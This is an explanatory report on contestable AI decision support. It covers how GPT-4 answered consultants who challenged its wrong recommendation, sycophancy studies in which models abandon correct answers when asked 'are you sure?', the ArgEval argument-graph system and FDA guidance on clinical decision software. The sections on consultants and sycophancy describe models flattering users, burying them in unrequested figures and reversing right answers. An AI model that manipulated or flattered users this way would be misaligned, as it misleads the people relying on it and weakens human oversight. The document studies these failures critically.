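The main objection to evaluative AI is that busy people won't compare options, or will look only at the ones they already favour. Miller accepts much of the first point. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the user has time to explore, and expects people to prefer tools that take less effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. The show of hands for Prudence is poor evidence against this, because the audience did not have to do the extra work.

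The experiments had different results for decision time. Le and colleagues found no extra time, perhaps because three prices and six facts are quick to compare. In the word task, people took 20 seconds longer per decision, with no significant gain in accuracy. That would add 20 minutes to a day of 60 decisions, a delay a clinic could reasonably accept for suspicious lesions but not for routine prescriptions. The extra effort may also help people learn, which accuracy during the task does not measure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a nutrition experiment in which people who saw explanations without recommendations learned more than people who had no AI.

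The second part of the objection is harder to assess. Le and colleagues gave people the evidence for all three prices, so their good results do not show what happens when users must choose which options to examine. About two-thirds of the people who could request a second opinion never did, which suggests that many would not examine alternatives either. Starting with a favourite is not necessarily harmful. The best trainee anaesthetists did so, but they then looked for evidence against it. By contrast, the used-car buyers saw conflicting verdicts and mostly behaved as they had before.

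A system could therefore show users what they are unlikely to request. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, it could start with the asymmetric shape and the colour change, and then show her melanoma even if she hasn't asked about it. The exercise experiment suggests that people feel no less in control when a system offers an alternative unprompted than when they enter their own. But the system would then be choosing which alternative deserves her attention, and Miller wanted to leave that choice to her.

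## Consultants challenging GPT-4: how language models respond to disagreement

A user who thinks a chatbot's recommendation is wrong can say so in an ordinary message and get a reply within seconds, whereas FINALYZER's screens had no place for an objection. Language models have handled objections badly, both by defending wrong answers and by abandoning right ones.

### A memo about three clothing brands

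*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested how GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task concerned a fictional clothing company with one brand each for men, women and children. Consultants had up to an hour to read interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. They then wrote a memo telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue.

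The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, because solving it required combining the spreadsheet with details from the interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a set of notes on the paper, 84.5% of consultants without AI recommended the right brand, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

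A later working paper by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, examines what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's output. Of the 244 who used GPT-4 on this task, 72 tried to "validate" its answers. State of AI, a consultant's website, lists their methods as checking facts, exposing inconsistencies and arguing for alternatives. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* also mentions requests for clarification or justification. Validation therefore includes both asking "why?" and objecting, which may need different kinds of reply.

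Walsh reports 4,339 logged prompts, which probably came from more people than the 72 consultants. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, count nearly 5,000 interactions for all 244 consultants, so if the 72 had written all the logged prompts, they would account for almost 90% of those interactions. A training company's newsletter, Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, reports 132 validation attempts. If that is right, the average was fewer than two per person, and the evidence about long arguments comes from a small number of conversations.

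### How the replies escalated

The researchers sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. The examples come from Walsh's account.

| Appeal | Examples in GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologising for an error but calling it minor; displaying calculations; replying that the consultant had supplied no financial data |
| Logic (logos) | Comparing the brands' figures; reframing the analysis to support the original recommendation |
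| Emotion (pathos) | Telling consultants that their assessment was correct; echoing their wording; writing "we" |

When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". *Validating LLM Output?*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on the same research, adds in its abstract that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested.

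These categories make it hard to distinguish manipulation from a good answer. A consultant who asks for a justification wants figures and comparisons, which count as appeals to logic. The reply about missing financial data counts as deflecting responsibility, but if the consultant had forgotten to paste in the spreadsheet, the consultant needed to know that the data was missing. To separate manipulation from good answers, the researchers would have to check whether each statement was true and whether it dealt with the objection.

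The escalation may also partly reflect which conversations continued. Consultants had little reason to object again once GPT-4 accepted an objection, so the conversations that reached a third objection would mostly be those in which it had not conceded. Some of the persuasion would also have appeared without any objections. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with language models, found that their replies contained more persuasive techniques than people's replies to the same topics on Reddit, even when nobody had told the models to persuade. A fair test of escalation would compare GPT-4's replies to objections with its replies at the same point in conversations where nobody objected.

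### Were the consultants misled?

Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the study's model dates from 2023, that the business case may have no correct answer, and that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor.

The study can show only so much about current systems because it tested an older model, and developers have since changed how they train models. Lifshitz, one of the researchers, therefore goes too far when she tells Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Doubt about the correct answer is a weaker objection. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% picked the same brand out of three, so something in the case presumably favours it. They worked for one firm and could all have applied the same mistaken convention, but it seems more likely that they solved the case.

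The point about defending a position is the most serious. Insisting on a recommendation is a fault only when the recommendation is wrong, and most of the consultants with GPT-4 submitted the right brand. Some consultants may have objected to a correct recommendation, in which case GPT-4 should have kept it, although flattery was still a bad way to defend it.

The researchers randomly assigned access to GPT-4, so the experiment shows that access reduced consultants' accuracy on this task. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives the average drop as 19 percentage points. But the drop doesn't show that GPT-4's replies to objections misled anyone, because consultants could have copied its first answer without questioning it.

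Candelon and colleagues group 244 consultants by how they used GPT-4. "Cyborgs" (60%) kept up a running dialogue with it, "centaurs" (14%) used it for selected subtasks, and "self-automators" (27%) handed over nearly everything. Some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and were "sometimes convinced" when it confidently justified a wrong answer, though it is unclear how many people this happened to.

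Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that they asked narrow questions, such as the formula for compound annual growth. Perhaps doing the analysis themselves protected them. But they chose to work this way, and consultants who could already solve the case had less reason to discuss it with GPT-4.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) treats the tactics as manipulation that complicates human oversight. To establish that, researchers would need to record what consultants believed before they objected and then randomly vary the reply. One group could see GPT-4's usual defence and another a plain list of the evidence for and against each brand. If more people in the first group abandoned a correct view, the rhetoric would be the cause.

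An experiment on politics suggests that GPT-4's many figures could have influenced the consultants. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to models that tried to change their opinions. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 2.3 percentage points more than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. However, these models were told to persuade, unlike GPT-4 in the consulting task. *Spontaneous Persuasion* found that models told to persuade relied even more on information than models without such instructions and stopped encouraging users to reflect, so the political results may exaggerate what happens in an ordinary conversation.

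### Giving way to "are you sure?"

Other researchers found the opposite problem at about the same time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants factual questions, then said they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. This is a form of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

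*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, which put similar challenges to ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average. Every model was less accurate after the challenge, by an average of 17%.

Both experiments are now old, but the behaviour was still common in 2025. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models switched to a challenger's answer. They switched 56.1% of the time after a full rebuttal with reasoning, and 84.5% of the time after a "Sure Rebuttal", one of the casual styles tested.

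Language models also seem to change their answers when challenged on medical questions. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical advice. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 44% and from right to wrong in 15%. Most changes were therefore improvements, partly because the researchers always argued for the opposite of the model's answer and so gave it the correction when it was wrong. A doctor who objects to a model's answer doesn't know whether that answer was right or wrong.

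### What may decide whether a model yields

GPT-4 was among the models in both 2023 experiments, so whether a model insists or gives way must depend on the situation as well as the model.

One difference is what the user asks for. Asking "Are you sure?" after a factual question suggests that the answer is wrong, while a consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify its choice of brand invites it to defend that choice. The model can also change a factual answer in a word, but reversing its choice of brand would mean contradicting several paragraphs of analysis already in its input. This explanation is plausible, but the consultant study did not test it.

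*Challenging the Evaluator* found that models were more likely to side with a challenger when the challenge came as a user's reply than when they judged both answers side by side. The arguments were the same in both cases, so the conversational setting itself affected the models' judgments.

Training probably explains much of this. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People and the automated raters trained to imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. GPT-4 apologised to the consultants, agreed with them and praised them while keeping its recommendation, and this behaviour may have the same origin. If so, training a model only to stop changing its answers when challenged could leave the flattery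 intact.

### What a reversal shows

Suppose a model's answers are wrong 10% of the time. When a user asks "are you sure?", it reverses 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. These rates are invented. Out of 1,000 answers, the result is:

| | Model reverses | Model keeps its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer was wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First answer was right | 270 | 630 | 900 |
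| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the first answer was wrong | 18% | 6% | 10% |

If the model reverses its answer when challenged, the chance that the first answer was wrong rises from 10% to about 18%. That is a reason to check, but the first answer is still probably right. If the model keeps its answer, the chance falls to about 6%, which is only mildly reassuring.

If a user always accepted the model's final answer, challenging it would lower accuracy from 90% to at most 69%. The challenge could correct at most 60 wrong answers, and it would make 270 right ones wrong. Accuracy falls even though the model is twice as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, because many more of its initial answers are right.

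The same calculation works for any pair of rates:

*odds that the first answer was wrong, after a reversal = odds before × (share of wrong answers reversed ÷ share of right answers reversed)*

Here the odds that the first answer was wrong rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. A reversal would make the first answer more likely wrong than right only if the model reversed wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones. If the two rates are equal, as they are for a model that always gives way or never does, the response to a challenge is no evidence about whether the first answer was right. So if GPT-4 kept its recommendation whatever the consultants objected, as Walsh's account suggests, they could not infer from its persistence whether the recommendation was right.

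However, users don't challenge answers at random. Suppose that the answers a doctor doubts are wrong 30% of the time and that the model's reversal rates are the same for these answers as for others. If the model reverses its answer, the chance that the original was wrong rises to 46%. If it keeps its answer, the chance falls to 20%, which is still twice the error rate of an average answer. Asking "are you sure?" five times doesn't give the doctor five independent pieces of evidence, because each reply depends on those before it.

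To do this calculation for a real system, a hospital needs two rates: how often the model abandons right answers when challenged, and how often it abandons wrong ones. Both must come from the hospital's own kind of case and from objections like those its doctors make. Studies that report only the first rate are not enough. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) has the right design because it tests models with both corrective and misleading challenges.

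### Objections that bring new evidence

A bare "are you sure?" gives the model no new information about the patient. If the doctor instead writes that last week's blood test showed much weaker kidneys than the one on file, that is a reason for the model to drop nitrofurantoin. He can then check whether the reply uses the new result and compare that result with the limit in the guideline, rather than treat the reversal as only a signal.

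A doctor who challenges a model should still be careful, because bad evidence can also change its answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, more detailed reasoning made models more likely to accept an objection, even when the objection was wrong. In *SycEval*, objections that cited a source were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. A doctor who misremembers a guideline but argues his case well could get the system to withdraw a correct warning.

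He can guard against this by entering the case in a new conversation with the new blood test included. If the model still recommends something other than nitrofurantoin, the blood test rather than his insistence probably changed the recommendation. He could also try objecting with a fact that shouldn't matter, such as a normal blood sugar reading. If the model reverses for that too, its reversals are weak evidence that his objections are sound.

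The consultant study likewise advises people to check facts outside the chat. It also suggests that organisations use "judge agents", separate language models that criticise the first one's output. The finding that models are less likely to give way when they compare two answers side by side offers some support for judge agents, but it doesn't show that the models judge better.

### What developers ask of their models

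OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec has included a section against sycophancy since February 2025. For objective questions, the section says that the facts in an answer should not depend on the user's phrasing, and that the model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user, though it may acknowledge why the user thinks otherwise. The Model Spec also rules out steering users through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis, and asks models to be open about how confident they are.

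Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be diplomatically honest, and deliberately vague answers that placate people count as a breach of honesty. Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. When Claude reasons before answering, that reasoning should reflect what actually drives its behaviour. Models often failed to meet this standard, known as faithfulness, in tests before the constitution was published.

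The two documents seem to require much the same behaviour in the bladder infection case. If the doctor only asks "are you sure?", the model should re-examine the case, say how confident it is and keep its recommendation unless it finds a mistake. If he supplies a new blood test, the model should change its recommendation when the result warrants it. GPT-4 could show the consultants its figures under either document, provided the figures were accurate and included any that favoured another brand. Using flattery to defend a weak conclusion would be harder to justify under either.

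Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In April 2025, two months after OpenAI added a section on sycophancy to its Model Spec, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem, which fits what Sharma and colleagues had found about people's preferences.

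OpenAI has since reported some progress. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, it said that the score on its sycophancy test, where lower is better, had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. The company designed and ran the test itself, and a low score doesn't show that a model handles objections well. A model that ignored every objection would never wrongly give way, so a hospital would also need to know how often the model accepts a correction when the doctor is right.

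## ArgEval: correcting a recommendation by editing its arguments

A doctor who corrects a language model in conversation may find that it rejects a good objection or accepts a bad one, and even a successful correction doesn't carry over to the next patient. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents an alternative called ArgEval. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes arguments for and against each treatment, and a fixed formula turns the arguments into a score. A doctor who disagrees edits the arguments or their numbers, much as MYCIN's developers could edit its rules, and the formula recalculates the score without her having to persuade the model.

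### Arguments with numbers attached

ArgEval stores its arguments in a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which has four parts:

- Arguments: statements such as "this patient should have surgery" or "surgery is too risky in this part of the brain".
- Supports: links from an argument to another that it favours.
- Attacks: links from an argument to another that it counts against.
- Base scores: a number from 0 to 1 for each argument, giving its strength before the others are taken into account.

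The scoring rule, DF-QuAD, first combines all the supporters of a treatment into one number and all its attackers into another:

*combined strength = 1 − (1 − first strength) × (1 − second strength) × …*

It then moves the treatment's base score up or down, depending on which side is stronger:

*if support is stronger: score = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)*

*if attack is stronger: score = base − base × (attack − support)*

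Suppose a treatment has a base score of 0.6, one supporter at 0.5 and one attacker at 0.3. Support is stronger by 0.2, so the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If a doctor thinks the objection is more serious and raises the attacker to 0.8, attack is stronger by 0.3, and the score falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. When arguments have their own supporters and attackers, the rule starts with the outermost arguments and works inwards.

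The rule treats every argument as a separate reason. If the language model writes the same supporting argument twice in different words, the combined support rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the original score from 0.68 to 0.78. A doctor checking the graph therefore has to look for repetition as well as false statements.

The meaning of a base score of 0.5 is also unclear. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) allows it to be read as either the initial credence in an argument or the argument's importance. These can differ a lot, since a doctor may be certain of a side effect that hardly matters. MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar problem.

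The effect of an edit also depends on the formula. In the system described in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), an isolated argument with a base score of 0 has a strength of 0.50, and one with a base score of 1 has a strength of only 0.73. Deleting an argument in that system can therefore change the result more than greatly lowering its score.

### From guidelines to a patient

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model extracted 179 treatments from four clinical guidelines, and the researchers kept nine common ones. For each, the model wrote a general set of arguments, gave them base scores and stated when each argument applies. One argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves "eloquent" parts of the brain, which control functions such as speech and movement, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky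 scale, which measures how well someone manages daily life.

For a new patient, the model reads the case description and fills in a form with the facts that the arguments depend on. ArgEval then removes the arguments that don't apply and scores the rest. The doctor can see the arguments for and against every treatment, as Miller's evaluative AI requires, although she also sees a ranking.

In the better versions of ArgEval, every treatment starts with a base score of 0.5, so its final score is above 0.5 exactly when the arguments for it outweigh those against it.

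### One corrected case

The researchers invented 360 patients by combining four ages, three results of a tumour DNA test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. They then used rules informed and reviewed by an oncologist to label each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, which gave 3,240 labels.

They then corrected ArgEval's output for one elderly patient, who was in good general condition and had a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval rightly recommended 40 gray (Gy) of radiotherapy. But it ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and 60 Gy of radiotherapy, above temozolomide, a suitable chemotherapy drug.

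The two mistakes had different causes. Four arguments for 60 Gy outweighed two correct arguments that the lower dose usually suits elderly patients better. The researchers slightly raised the base scores of the two arguments against 60 Gy and lowered those of the four in favour. The arguments about surgery were right, but the language model had not applied the objections to tumours in the thalamus. The researchers left these arguments unchanged and clarified the descriptions of two items on the form.

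These edits corrected the patient's recommendations and improved the results for the whole set. The table compares ArgEval with the language model alone, which scored each treatment directly, and with ArgLLMs-O, which writes new arguments for every patient. All three methods used the same model, gpt-oss-20b.

| | Labels matched | Agreement with the ideal ranking (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| ArgEval before the edits | 80.09% | 0.965 |
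| ArgEval after the edits | 87.84% | 0.978 |
| Language model alone | 87.75% | 0.958 |
| ArgLLMs-O (four versions) | 84.29–86.76% | 0.963–0.974 |

The edits produced a net gain of about 251 matching labels. One case could have such a large effect partly because the invented patients are so alike. A third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, so the clearer descriptions alone could affect the surgery score of 120 patients. A correction would probably affect a smaller share of real patients, who differ in many more ways.

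The edited system beat every other method using the same language model, as Dejl and colleagues point out, but it matched only about three more labels than the language model alone. They had also deliberately chosen a version of ArgEval with moderate performance, which left more room for improvement. With another language model, Qwen3-30B, the best version matched 88.18% of labels without any edits. ArgEval has a clearer advantage in efficiency. Because it reuses its arguments, the version in the case study had generated less than a tenth as much text as the language model alone.

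The label measure is also lenient. A score between 0.5 and 1 counts as a match for "recommended", between 0.25 and 0.75 for "maybe recommended", and between 0 and 0.5 for "not recommended". A system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would apparently match every label. For this patient, the edits moved 60 Gy from just above 0.5 to just below it. That counts as a corrected label, although a doctor would still see 0.50 after rounding. The ranking measure is more informative here, and it improved less.

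An oncologist helped choose the patients' characteristics for the test and reviewed the list of treatments and the labelling rules. But the researchers made the corrections themselves and knew the right answers. They leave studies with users to future work. The test shows that a correction can help with other cases once someone has found the error. It is unknown whether doctors would find the error by reading the arguments.

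### How far the graph is faithful

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations of this kind as "faithful by construction". This is true of the calculation, because the score depends only on the arguments, links and numbers in the graph. A doctor who deletes an argument can therefore see exactly how much it contributed. When a language model is asked why it gave an answer, its explanation isn't guaranteed to reflect how it produced that answer.

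But the language model chose the arguments, scored them, decided when they apply and read the patient's description. The graph shows the results of these steps but not the reasons for them. If a doctor asks why an objection has a base score of 0.4, the only answer is that the model produced that number when prompted. ArgEval records which guideline passages mention each treatment, so the doctor can check an argument against them, but it doesn't link passages to individual arguments.

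A graph can also explain a score faithfully and still be a bad graph. Eight versions of ArgEval, all using the same guidelines and gpt-oss-20b, produced graphs that faithfully explained their scores, but they matched between 44% and 85% of the labels, depending on settings such as whether the arguments had arguments of their own. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. They acknowledge that it assumes someone has already built the graph correctly, which they call a core bottleneck.

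Missing arguments are particularly hard to notice. For the patient with the tumour in the thalamus, ArgEval had removed valid objections to surgery because the form was wrong. A doctor who read only the remaining arguments would have seen nothing false. To notice the omission, she would have had to check the form, which ArgEval lets her do, or remember the objections herself.

### Working backwards from the answer

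A doctor may know which result she wants without knowing which numbers to change. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding the changes automatically. Each link in its graphs also has a weight from 0 to 1 that expresses how relevant one argument is to another, and the method changes these weights rather than the base scores. The user chooses a target score. The program changes each weight slightly to measure the effect on the score, then adjusts all the weights to bring the score closer to the target, and repeats this until the score is within 0.01 of it. In the paper's example, a film has a score of 0.827 and a user thinks it should be 0.3.

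The method reached its target on every randomly generated graph tested, but the target was always the midpoint of the range of scores that the weights could produce. In the example with a score of 0.68, ignoring the supporter gives 0.42 and ignoring the attacker gives 0.80, so changing the weights can produce any score between those two but none outside them.

Changing base scores removes these limits. If the attacker's base score is 1 and the supporter's is 0, the treatment scores 0, and if they are reversed, it scores 1. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, prove a similar result for whole rankings. In the kind of layered graph they tested, a user who can change every base score can put the options in any order. Their program found suitable changes in at least 99 of 100 random graphs of each size.

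The search has a legitimate use, because it tells a doctor what she would have to believe in order to reject the recommendation. If she would have to treat a minor side effect as decisive, she may decide that the recommendation was right after all. But the same search can supply a justification for a conclusion she has already reached. Each of these edits lowers the score in the example from 0.68 to about 0.50:

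| Number changed | From | To | What the edit implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.30 | 0.67 | The objection is much more serious |
| Supporter | 0.50 | 0.13 | The benefit hardly counts |
| Treatment's own base score | 0.60 | 0.38 | The treatment is worse, for no stated reason |

The formula gives no medical grounds for choosing between these edits. Kampik and colleagues prefer the smallest total change, which here is the last edit, the only one that doesn't address the arguments. The edited graph is as faithful to the calculation as before, but a colleague who reads it can't tell whether the new number came from a clinical trial or from a doctor's wish to prescribe something else.

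The researchers who corrected ArgEval also worked backwards, choosing numbers that would bring the score for 60 Gy just below 0.5. They had good reason to, because the treatment was labelled unsuitable. But a doctor who mistakenly favoured a treatment could follow the same steps.

One safeguard is to limit which numbers people can change. When Kampik and colleagues allowed changes only to the middle layers of the graph, their program reached the chosen ranking in 83–87% of graphs with three options and 24–33% of those with eight. A longer search might have succeeded more often, so this limit offers little protection when there are few options. A hospital could also make doctors enter their evidence and the new number before they see its effect on the ranking. This would make it harder to drift towards a particular result by trial and error, though it wouldn't stop someone determined to get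 one.

### One patient or every later patient

Earlier systems of this kind apply a correction only to the current case. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on which ArgLLMs-O is based. In this method, a language model builds a new graph for each claim it checks. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) lets users of the method change base scores or add arguments, and then revises its answer to that one question. In ArgEval, an edit to the general arguments also changes the scores for every later patient to whom those arguments apply. Dejl and colleagues call the first kind of correction local and the second global.

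The difference affects who should be allowed to make them. The last column of this table is a suggestion and is not part of ArgEval.

| Correction | Example | Patients affected | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the patient | The form gives the wrong tumour location | One | The treating doctor |
| An exception | An elderly patient is unusually fit, so the argument about age counts for less | One | The treating doctor, with a recorded reason |
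| How the model reads cases | The form doesn't explain that the thalamus counts as risky to operate on | All later patients with such tumours | A specialist and whoever maintains the system |
| A general argument or its base score | The objection to 60 Gy in elderly patients is too weak | All later patients to whom it applies | The group responsible for the hospital's guidelines |

The treating doctor can already override a recommendation, so letting her correct her own patient's case gives her no new power over anyone else's patients. A global edit changes the advice other doctors receive, possibly without their knowledge. If the doctor with the unusually fit patient lowered the general base score of the argument about age, the system might start recommending 60 Gy for frail patients she has never met.

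Yin, Miller and colleagues recognise that users may add misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident. They suggest letting only authorised people contribute and giving more weight to trusted contributors. These measures would help more against sabotage than against an honest mistake by a respected consultant, who would have both permission and a high trust rating.

Strict approval has a drawback too, because a known error stays in the system while a committee considers it. A reasonable compromise is to apply the doctor's correction to her own patient immediately and forward it to the committee as a proposal. If eight doctors independently make the same local correction, the general argument is probably wrong.

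### Noticing a harmful correction

Before a global edit takes effect, the hospital can rerun past cases and list every recommendation that would change. This check is reliable for edits to base scores, because the formula always gives the same result for the same numbers. It is less reliable for edits such as the clearer descriptions on the form, because the language model has to read the cases again and its readings can vary.

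Specialists should then examine the changed cases individually. Edits that improve results overall can still introduce errors, and Dejl and colleagues report only the net result of their edits. A net gain of 251 correct labels could mean 251 corrections and no new mistakes, or 300 corrections and 49 new mistakes. Checking random cases instead can easily miss such mistakes. If an edit wrongly changes the recommendation for 5% of patients, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

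Past cases won't reveal every problem, because the edit may harm only a kind of patient the hospital has not yet seen. The hospital could watch for a rise in overrides after the edit, but doctors who follow the new advice without checking it won't override it. Patients' outcomes would be better evidence, but they take months to appear, and a hospital that treats few people with glioblastoma could easily miss a modest difference.

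It could also keep the old version running for a while and tell doctors when the two versions disagree, which would direct their attention to the patients affected by the edit. But in the used-car experiment, people who saw conflicting verdicts were hardly any better at rejecting wrong advice. The notice would therefore have to show which argument had changed and why, so that the doctor had something specific to check.

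## Medical software and automated decisions: legal rights to review and challenge

A hospital that installs a system like ArgEval can decide who may inspect and correct its recommendations, though legislators have limited that choice for some systems. US developers can keep certain medical software outside device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, people affected by some automated decisions can demand an explanation and contest the result.

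### The independent-review test

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device in the US, and its developer may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In December 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the four criteria that such software must meet:

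1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
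4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency applies these criteria. A single blood test result counts as medical information, while continuous readings from a glucose monitor count as a pattern. A system that recommends nitrofurantoin based on one kidney test result and a guideline could therefore pass the first two criteria. A tool that analyzes photographs of skin lesions for cancer fails the first criterion, even if it clearly presents the evidence for each diagnosis.

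For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals and patients the software is for
- the medical information it needs, and how good that information has to be
- a plain-language account of how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- facts about the particular patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

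The agency had asked for much the same in 2022. One of its examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. The software identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record.

Such a display would help the doctor treating the bladder infection, but it might not expose the mistake, because the kidney result was two years old rather than missing. He would notice only if the screen showed the test date or the developer had defined old results as a data-quality problem.

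The guidance also sets a low standard for faithfulness. It allows a summary of the general approach, such as "AI/ML techniques", and says it helps to show clearly how the logic was applied to the patient. MYCIN's printed rules would show this, but a language model could give a rationale that looks just as clear without reflecting how it reached its recommendation.

The criterion concerns whether the software is intended to enable clinicians to carry out the review. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but developers do not have to show that clinicians carry out the review in ordinary practice.

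### What changed in January 2026

In 2022 the FDA had interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software failed it if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, because the agency regarded this as directing the clinician, or if it was for urgent decisions. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance attracted criticism.

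The new guidance keeps the first limit, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

That is very close to the nitrofurantoin case, but fosfomycin might also suit the same patient. If so, a system that names only nitrofurantoin might not qualify. The National Law Review notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A developer can avoid the question by listing both drugs, optionally in order of preference.

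The 2022 rule thus gave developers a reason to show alternatives, much as Miller recommends, and the relaxation weakens that reason. The relaxation is sensible when only one treatment is suitable, since adding bad options to the list doesn't help. But a developer who wrongly believes that only one is suitable will now build software that leaves out the others, and the doctor will have to think of them unprompted.

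The second change moves urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still fails the criteria, but now because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. For instance, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems can benefit from the relaxed policy, but software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours can't.

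Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the FDA has also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, which result from overreliance, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them. An explanation can do little about errors of omission, because a doctor who receives no alert has no recommendation to question.

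The argument about time is sound, but it applies to more than emergencies. Suppose a doctor receives 40 routine recommendations a day and needs two minutes to review each one properly. Reviewing them all would take 80 minutes, which few clinics would set aside. Because none of the decisions is urgent, the software can pass the test even though the doctor has no time for the review that justifies the exemption.

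The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers remains a device, even if it explains itself perfectly.

### Source attributes in health records

A second federal rule covered the predictive tools inside electronic health records. It is part of a voluntary certification programme for health software, but more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

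Under the rule, developers who supply a predictive tool as part of certified software must give users facts about it, called source attributes. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these are meant to help users judge for themselves whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The definition of a predictive tool covers any technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation.

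HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health-technology association, lists many of the attributes. They include:

- who developed and funded the tool
- what it is for, and which uses are out of scope
- which data the developer used to train and test it
- whether it uses demographic data or social circumstances, such as housing.

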